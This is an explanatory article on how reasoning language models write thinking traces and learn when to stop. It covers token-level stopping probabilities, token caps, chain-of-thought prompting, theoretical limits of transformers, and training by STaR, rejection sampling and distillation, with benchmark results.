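# How reasoning models are trained to think before answering and to decide when to stop

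## What is a thinking trace, and how does a model produce and end one?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers a question. Researchers call this work, which is ordinary text, the thinking trace or the chain of thought. On a hard math problem, the trace may contain a first attempt, a check that fails, and a second attempt using another method. On an easy question, it may be only a few lines. An ordinary language model will also write out steps if a user asks, but the term "reasoning model" covers only models trained to write them.

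OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, says traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Users pay for every token and wait while the model writes them, so when the model stops thinking affects both the price and the speed of its answer.

### One token at a time

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is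 added, "the" becomes the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.77.

A model writes everything by repeating this loop. Each new token requires another run of the network and then becomes part of the input for every later token.

### The parts of a response

A reasoning model's response consists of a trace, an end-of-thinking token, and an answer, in that order. *ESTAR* (2026), a paper on stopping early, numbers the positions so that a trace of $\ell$ tokens occupies positions 1 to $\ell$, the end-of-thinking token is at $\ell+1$, and the answer starts at $\ell+2$. The same network generates all three parts one token at a time, with no separate module for the answer. It has learned to write work in progress before the end-of-thinking token and an answer after it.

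Models learn this layout in training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Part of the reward depended on whether the model used the reasoning tags correctly (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

A short arithmetic problem shows the parts at work. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace names Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller and then repeats the division with the remainder:

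1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The second line of the trace needs the 147 from the first, and the model can read it there because the trace is part of its own input. The last nonzero remainder is 21, and the model ends the trace by stating that the divisor is 21. In the answer that follows, it names the method and gives the result. The model could also have continued the trace by checking that 1071 is 21 × 51 and 462 is 21 × 22, which would have used more tokens without changing the answer.

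Users often see a substitute for the trace. Anthropic's interface returns at most a summary written by a second model, and OpenAI also withholds the raw text. Both companies still bill for the full trace. In a sample bill from OpenAI, 1,024 of the response's 1,186 tokens are reasoning.

### Stopping is a prediction too

The end-of-thinking token belongs to the vocabulary like any other token, so the model gives it a probability at every step of the trace. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, a paper on training models to stop sooner, treat this number as the model's own stopping decision. Write $p_t$ for it at step $t$. For the trace to end exactly at step $t$, the software must draw some other token at every earlier step and then draw the end-of-thinking token:

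$$P(\text{stop at } t) = p_t \prod_{s<t} (1 - p_s)$$

Each $p_s$ depends on the text so far, so the formula describes the chances along one particular sequence of text. Two traces for the same question soon diverge, and each then has its own stopping probabilities.

In the simplest case, the probability of ending the trace is the same at every step, say $p = 1/5{,}000$. Let $m$ be the average number of steps until the trace ends. The model always takes one step, and with probability $1-p$ the trace continues, with an average of $m$ steps still to go. So $m = 1 + (1-p)m$, which gives $m = 1/p = 5{,}000$ tokens, including the end-of-thinking token. Individual traces vary widely, with half ending by step 3,466 and about 14% running past 10,000. Raising $p$ to 1/2,500 would halve the average length and lowering it to 1/10,000 would double it, though either change would be far too small to notice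 at any single step.

Five thousand tokens is a realistic figure. Brown and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged 4,829 tokens per response, including the answer, on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

A constant probability still describes a trained model poorly, because it would make the first step the most likely place to stop and would end many traces mid-sentence. In a useful model, $p_t$ stays close to zero during a calculation and rises where an answer could reasonably begin. *ThinkBrake* (2025) builds a stopping method on this idea. At the end of each sentence, the method compares the probability of the end-of-thinking token with that of the most likely alternative, on the premise that the gap narrows as useful reasoning runs out.

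When a trace ends also depends on how the software picks tokens. Some systems always take the most likely token instead of sampling at random. The trace then ends at the first step where the end-of-thinking token is more likely than any other, so if its probability $p$ stayed at 1/5,000, the trace would never end.

### When a token cap ends the trace

Some traces end because they hit a token cap, a limit that a user or developer sets on the length of the whole response. The cap halts the loop without changing the stopping probabilities. If that happens during the trace, the response has no answer. OpenAI marks such a response "incomplete" and warns that users may pay for reasoning without receiving any visible text. It suggests that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try these models.

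With a constant $p$ of 1/5,000, a cap of 8,192 tokens would cut off about 19% of traces, and a cap of 16,384 about 4%. The average length would fall to roughly 4,030 and 4,810 tokens, respectively. Brown and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B under these caps and recorded averages of 4,172 and 4,829. The close match is partly luck, since a mixture of easy questions with short traces and hard questions with long ones can produce the same averages. But the comparison shows that a reported average length depends on the cap as well as on the model.

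Accuracy also depends on the cap, so Brown and colleagues score each model in two ways. For "natural" accuracy, they count a response with an unfinished trace as wrong. For "forced" accuracy, they first prompt the model to give a final answer if its response reached the cap. Under the 16,384-token cap, Qwen3-4B's natural accuracy was 93.89% and its forced accuracy was 95.23%. The 1.34-point gap comes from questions that the model could already answer correctly but had not yet answered when the cap stopped it.

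### How training changes the probabilities

Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Developers then turn it into a reasoning model with two main kinds of further training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of example responses. At each position the training procedure applies a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the example's token. Brown and colleagues point out that inside a trace this penalty splits in two. If $q$ is the probability of the example's token $z$ given that the model does not stop, then

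$$-\log P(z) = -\log(1-p_t) - \log q$$

The first term trains the model to continue, and the second trains it to choose what to write next. A 5,000-token example, counting its end-of-thinking token, therefore has 4,999 tokens that train the model to continue and one that trains it to stop. If the model could learn only a constant stopping probability $p$ from such examples, it would learn $p = 1/5,000$. A model trained to imitate examples thus learns their length as well as their content.

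Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. DeepSeek released several small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Reinforcement learning requires no example response. The model writes its own responses, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. Four terms recur in the literature:

- The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.
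- A rollout is one complete response that the model writes during training.
- The reward is a number that scores a rollout. When an automatic check computes it, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on a program, researchers speak of a verifiable reward.
- The advantage is how far a rollout's reward lies above or below a baseline.

DeepSeek-AI had the model write 16 rollouts for each question. If four of them reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, including the end-of-thinking token at the place where each rollout used it. A reward for right answers therefore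 also trains the model's decision about when to stop, even if the reward does not depend on length.

### Measuring the result

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A model can use more of it by producing a longer trace, or by sampling many responses and combining them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that the model's accuracy rose as it thought for longer. Combining responses also raised its accuracy on the AIME, a competition described below, from 74% with one response per problem to 83% when the most common answer among 64 responses counted.

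A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, averaged over samples. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability 0.2, pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Pass@10 counts a question as solved even if nine of the ten answers are wrong, and a user without an answer key would still have to work out which one to believe.

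Four benchmarks recur in the experiments on reasoning models:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-question contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number.
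- GPQA contains expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most papers report results on its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.

According to OpenAI, GSM8K and MATH had already become so easy by September 2024 that they no longer distinguished the best models from one another. Researchers still use both on small models, where automatic grading makes it simple to compare training methods.

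### From prompting to effort settings

The practice began with prompting. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that worked examples in the prompt led existing models to write intermediate steps and solve more problems, and Kojima and colleagues separately showed that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could do the same. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that had learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning. It solved 74% of the AIME problems on which GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, had averaged 12%. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with an account of its training, and a version by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* that September. The paper reports that the model scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500, but still thought for too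 long about some simple questions. Models of 2026 have an effort setting that lets the user influence how much they think. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, which Anthropic's *Effort* describes as a signal to the model and not a strict token budget. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) had it draw a pelican on a bicycle at several levels and reported the results in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. The drawing cost about 12 cents at "high" and 89 cents at "max".

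## Why does writing out intermediate steps help a language model?

About three years before the first reasoning models appeared, researchers found that writing out intermediate steps helps language models. These early experiments used no reinforcement learning, so they show what the steps contribute on their own.

### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

In 2021, language models could write short programs but often could not predict what those programs would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to the models having to answer immediately. They trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" first. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then the sum, 86. After fine-tuning on sums of up to eight digits, the larger scratchpad models could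 also add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, while models without a scratchpad failed completely. When evaluating polynomials, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) scored 50.7% with a scratchpad and 31.8% without.

The scratchpad format needed enough training data to help. When trained on only 374 human-written Python tasks, the scratchpad model predicted 5% of outputs correctly, compared with 10% for the direct model.

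Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar benefit without any training. They placed eight example questions with worked solutions in the prompt. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then solved 56.9% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only answers. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model incorrectly answered 27 when it gave only an answer, but reached the correct answer of 9 when it first wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9.

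Small models gained nothing at the time. PaLM 8B, for example, scored 4.1% with worked solutions and 4.9% without. Training has since enabled even models as small as Qwen3-4B to benefit from writing out intermediate steps.

Writing out steps can help even without worked examples in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added only the phrase "Let's think step by step", then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the GSM8K score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompting with eight worked examples scored higher, at 48.7%.

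All these methods produce one trace per question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples many traces and takes the most common answer. Sampling 40 traces per question raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method works when the wrong traces are spread across many different answers, so that the right answer is the most common. If a model is right in 40% of traces and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, then out of 40 votes the right answer gets about 16 and each wrong answer gets at most about 4. But if one wrong answer appears in half the traces, voting makes the model give that answer more often.

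### A fixed number of layers per token

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. At each token's position, a layer uses what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. A network with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 layer operations in a row, each depending on the one before, before it produces the next token. A longer question gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but doesn't add layers.

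Writing a token lifts this limit because the token re-enters the network at the bottom. The next pass can start from an intermediate result that the previous pass took all 60 layers to reach. If a network has $L$ layers and writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain has

$$L \times (T+1)$$

layer operations. For 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 60,060. Researchers at Google DeepMind call the longest chain that bypasses readable text a model's "opaque serial depth", and Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a measure that could help AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. Networks that repeat their layers can have a greater depth of this kind.

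Tracking five objects through a list of swaps shows why the length of the chain matters. The objects start in the order A B C D E, and each instruction exchanges the objects in two positions:

Swap 1 and 2: B A C D E  
Swap 2 and 4: B D C A E  
Swap 1 and 5: E D C A B  
Swap 3 and 4: E D A C B  
Swap 2 and 5: E B A C D  
Swap 1 and 3: A B E C D

Each line depends only on the line before it and one instruction, so a step is no harder in a list of 6,000 swaps than in a list of six. A model that answers at once has to process the whole list in a single pass. It can shorten the work by merging neighbouring swaps into pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on. Six swaps need three rounds of merging and 1,000 swaps need ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed.

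Some long tasks don't have this difficulty. To tell whether a coin is still heads up after many flips, a network only has to count the flips, which it can do in a few layers because their order doesn't matter.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Models that had the order after each rearrangement in their input solved the task. Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so to check whether this explained the result, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders without feeding them back in. Those models mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects.

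### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering. For a question of $n$ tokens:

- With no written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, using gates that can count.
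- If the number of steps grows like the logarithm of $n$, the transformer gains little.
- If the number of steps grows in proportion to $n$, it can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. The swap problem is of this kind, with the 120 possible orders of five objects as its states.
- If the number of steps can grow like $n^2$, $n^3$ or any other fixed power, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

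Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with about $T$ written steps can do the work of any circuit with $T$ logic gates. It writes the output of one gate per token, and each gate needs only values that are already in the text. They also explain why very short traces add so little. If each token has two possible values, there are $2^T$ possible traces, which is only $n$ when $T = \log_2 n$. A network of fixed depth could in effect try them all in parallel.

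Both papers assume, without proving it, that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. If it isn't, the swap problem might not need written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers increase slowly with the length of the text, and their constructions use an idealised form of attention, the operation that lets one position read from others. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed but allow a different network for each input length. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

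The limits have been a better guide to trained models than the constructions. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this limit that applies to any transformer, regardless of how it was trained. Replacing the trace with text that does not depend on its content caps accuracy at the best a fixed-depth circuit can achieve on the task. The theorem does not require the trace to be truthful or even readable.

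In experiments, four-layer transformers with a trace combined up to 128 rearrangements with perfect accuracy, but did no better than guessing without it. Models that answered directly could handle only short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer ones, as expected from the merging shortcut.

### Can meaningless tokens do the same job?

Wei and colleagues tested whether steps help only by giving the network more computation, in which case a row of dots should help too. LaMDA 137B, another Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly, 6.4% when it wrote dots first and 14.3% when it wrote steps first. It scored 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer, so it needed them in its input before it answered.

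Dots can still be useful. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to say whether a list contained three items that sum to zero when added digit by digit without carrying. It reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer and failed without them. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items, and the next layer can then look for a third item that completes the sum. The pairs are independent, so the network can process them all at once. Dots provide more positions for parallel work, but unlike written results, they do not lengthen the chain of dependent operations.

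The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included traces that split the task into independent sums. It did not learn this from traces in which later steps built on earlier ones.

Large models have since picked up the ability without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and asked for an immediate answer. Its accuracy was 31% without filler and 61% with it. This can still be consistent with the serial account. Each value in these equations depends on the one before, but there are only about four dependent steps, which can fit within the layers of a large network.

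Readings of the network's internal numbers support that explanation. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in order from lower to higher layers, as they did without it, but across many positions. When the model wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The benefit of filler also levelled off as the row of filler grew, and very long rows made accuracy worse.

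### Which questions benefit

The gains are largest in mathematics and in puzzles with symbols. Wei and colleagues measured these accuracies for PaLM 540B, with example questions in the prompt in both cases:

| Task | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-step arithmetic (SingleOp) | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Several-step arithmetic (MultiArith) | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
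| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| Questions that combine facts (StrategyQA) | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 80.5% | 95.4% |

Kojima and colleagues saw the same contrast with text-davinci-002. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the model's score from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four words, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA.

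The number of dependent steps seems to matter more than the subject. A typical CommonsenseQA item asks where someone would go to be among people, and answering takes a single association. One sports item has the soccer player Joao Moutinho catching a pass in an American football championship. To reject it, the model has to recall his sport and the championship's sport, then compare them. One-step arithmetic also had little room to improve, since PaLM already scored 94% on it.

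Depth cannot explain every gain, though. In another of Kojima and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-002 had to track which side of a coin faced up after each of four people either flipped it or left it alone. It scored 53.8%, close to chance, when it answered directly and 87.8% when it wrote out steps first. A transformer can count four flips in a single pass, but this one had apparently not learned to. It could write a correct sentence about one flip at a time. Writing out steps probably helps partly because it breaks an unfamiliar question into familiar pieces.

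### What models solve without a trace in 2026

Reasoning models depend heavily on their traces. He and colleagues let open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters write a trace for MATH-500 and AIME problems, then erased the trace before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the trace's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the trace did. When the models kept only the opening part, their accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. It seems that by the end of a trace, the model mostly has to copy a result it has already written.

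Some of the loss may occur because these models learned to answer after a trace, so erasing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to answer directly might do better on the same problems, and nobody knows the theoretical limit on how well such a model could do on MATH-500 or the AIME.

Short questions show this more directly. Brauer and colleagues suppressed the trace of Kimi K2.5, an open reasoning model, by supplying an empty thinking block. The model then correctly answered 39% of questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and 31% of the small systems of equations. Adding filler raised these scores to 48% and 46%. They also cite tests by Greenblatt in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of questions that chain three facts, and 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

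Smaller models struggle to connect even two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of several sizes and asked them for people's birth years. Every model scored at least 99.1% when the question required one fact. When the models had to identify an intermediate person first, most scored close to chance, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Those transformers lost most of their advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

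### What prompting could not do

Prompting got models to write out steps but not to check them reliably. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found that 46% were almost right, apart from a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. An error stays in the text, and later steps build on it. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and a fifty-step solution only 36%.

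The models' own probabilities were little help in finding the errors. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM 540B gave its different solutions very similar probabilities, after adjusting for length, and concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and incorrect ones. Majority voting avoids this problem by comparing final answers, without finding the faulty step in any trace.

To backtrack, a model must notice a bad step and have an alternative to try. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that scratchpads store earlier results but do not check whether each step follows from the last. Neither scratchpads nor chain-of-thought prompts keep alternative lines of work open. Tree-of-Thoughts prompting, a later method, added these alternatives and used a search program outside the model to manage them.

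Prompting also gave no dependable way to match the length of a trace to the difficulty of a question. Wei and colleagues used the same eight worked examples for nearly all their arithmetic tests, and when they rewrote the solutions more tersely, LaMDA's GSM8K score dropped from 14.3% to 11.1%. Small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. Self-consistency used more computation, but Wang and colleagues fixed the amount in advance at 40 traces per question, regardless of difficulty.

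## How is a model taught to reason by imitating worked traces?

A prompt has room for only a few worked examples, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning can use hundreds of thousands of examples, and afterwards the model writes traces without examples in the prompt. Good traces are hard to get in such numbers because people write them slowly, and a template can generate them only for tasks with a known general method, such as addition. Most researchers therefore have language models write the traces, then keep only the traces that pass a check.

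### What the loss teaches

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is the sum of the penalties described earlier for giving the example's tokens low probabilities. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applies this loss only to the response, so the model learns to write solutions and not questions.

Every token of the response counts equally in the loss. If a trace contains an arithmetic slip followed by its correction, training makes the model more likely to produce both. The loss measures only the probability the model gives to the example's next token, so it penalises a valid alternative step just as it penalises a mistake. The correctness of the answer affects training only through the researchers' choice of examples.

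### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with just ten worked examples. They also had 9,741 training questions from CommonsenseQA, with answers but no explanations, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a trace, which they call a rationale, and an answer for every training question.
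2. Keep each trace that ends in the right answer.
3. Where the model failed, show it the right answer as a hint and have it write a new trace. Keep the trace if it reaches that answer, and delete the hint from the saved example.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the traces kept in this round.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

One hinted example asks where you put grapes just before checking out and marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model then only has to write a trace explaining that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout. Without hints, a question that the model always gets wrong never enters the training set, and the loop stops making progress. Hints also speed up learning. On two-digit addition, accuracy with hints rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

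On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning, and hints made little difference. STaR also requires a model that already solves some problems, and it failed with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic.

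A check on the final answer lets some bad reasoning through. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, it gets 52% right, and 23% of the traces that pass the check are lucky guesses. With two options, the share of lucky guesses rises to 43%. When Zelikman and colleagues made sampling more random to collect more correct answers, more traces reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and the trained models got worse. Singh and colleagues tried hints but dropped them because they produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty steps.

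### Keeping correct samples is a simple form of reinforcement learning

STaR looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the filter makes it approximate reinforcement learning. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to question $x$, and let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The model's expected reward on a question is

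$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

To find out how to change the weights, take the gradient. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

A wrong response has $r = 0$, so it contributes nothing to the gradient and can be discarded. A correct response contributes $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction supervised fine-tuning on that response moves the weights. Training on the correct samples therefore moves the model toward higher expected reward.

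In the earlier example, where four of 16 rollouts were correct, the correct ones had an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. Filtering gives them weights of 1 and 0 instead. With fresh samples, the average gradient is the same, because $\nabla \log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own responses, so subtracting a fixed baseline only reduces noise. But STaR takes many training steps on the same batch, and as the model changes, the samples no longer represent what it would write. STaR also generates only one response per question, choosing the most likely token at each step, so it rarely explores.

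Rejection sampling explores more by drawing many responses per question and discarding the wrong ones. ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, repeats this over several rounds. For each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, they sampled 32 solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, and kept at most ten correct ones so that easy problems would not dominate. They then fine-tuned the original model and sampled again. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure whose two alternating steps match the sampling and the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning fitted its data perfectly, the new model would follow the distribution

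$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} r(x,y')\, p_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

This is the old model's distribution restricted to correct responses. A solution the old model could never write still has probability zero, though in practice what the model learns on one problem can carry over to others.

Three rounds brought the largest PaLM 2 model to 41.9% on MATH, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many samples. On a smaller set of programming problems, the second round lowered test accuracy, probably through overfitting. The model also learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones, even with one solution per question for the same set of about 5,000 questions. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because its own solutions are closer to what it would already write.

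### Learning traces from ordinary text

All these methods need questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) uses web text instead. A 7-billion-parameter model writes several short thoughts after each token of a passage. A thought gets a positive reward if it helps the model predict the next few tokens of the passage better than the average thought at that position does. For instance, if a proof skips a step, a thought that fills it in should make the next line easier to predict.

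At first, the thoughts make predictions worse, so a small added network controls how much each one influences the prediction. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either benchmark. Longer thoughts helped more. But the researchers fixed the length in advance and inserted the token that ends each thought, so the model did not learn when to stop. Writing thoughts after every token also takes a lot of computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages to predict the next token without writing thoughts.

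### Distillation from reasoning models

Once strong reasoning models existed, other models could learn from their traces. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a set of about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them on reasoning tasks. For each reasoning question, the researchers sampled several responses from an intermediate version of the model that had been trained by reinforcement learning, and kept only the correct ones. They also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens and the general ones 1,420.

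DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set, without any reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the 32-billion one 72.6%. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 9.3%.

To see whether a small model could do as well on its own, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps:

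| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on every benchmark, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek spent about 142,000 GPU-hours training R1-Zero and R1, and only about 5,000 creating the fine-tuning data. Distillation takes little compute once a strong teacher exists, but it cannot produce the first strong teacher. The result also comes from only one base model and one training recipe. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the students considerably.

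Distilling long traces into small models has since become the main approach, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026). *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists several public collections of such traces, including OpenThoughts and s1K.

### How many examples a model needs

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 817 examples, which raised its score from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. Training the original model on 114,000 OpenThoughts examples instead raised its scores to 50.2% and 80.6%. Training it on 100,000 short solutions from NuminaMath lowered its scores to 6.5% and 59.2%.

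The 817 problems came from a pool of tens of millions. Ye and colleagues removed every problem that a small math model could solve in a few attempts, then those that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models solved too often. They collected solutions from people and several models, and kept the ones that explained the hard steps at length and checked intermediate results often. Building the small set therefore took a lot of computation and relied on existing reasoning models.

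Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five levels of quality, judged by organisation, explanation and self-checking. Training on the best level instead of the worst added about 15 percentage points on the AIME. Problem difficulty had a similar effect. A model trained on 500 past AIME problems scored about 16 points higher than one trained on 500 easy problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in both cases.

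Ye and colleagues argue that the model learned the necessary mathematics in pretraining and that the examples only show it how to use that knowledge. To test this, they used the same 817 examples to train Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture with less mathematics in its pretraining. It scored 10.0% on the AIME.

But more data still helps. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on about a thousand times as many examples as LIMO, scored 15 points higher on the AIME and about the same on MATH-500.

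### Structure against content

If the student already knows the mathematics, the details of each calculation may matter less than how the trace fits together. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by damaging traces in different ways. They began with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and the AIME:

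| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |
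| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |

Training on traces full of false arithmetic still gave more than half of the benefit, but training on traces with all their steps shuffled gave none. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the phrases used in checking but not when to use them. It still wrote long responses, but over 92% of them opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

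Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the 2024 AIME has 30 problems across its two papers and each is worth 3.3 points. The drop to 2.7% shows that the content of the traces also matters in the extreme case. And a trace with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps.

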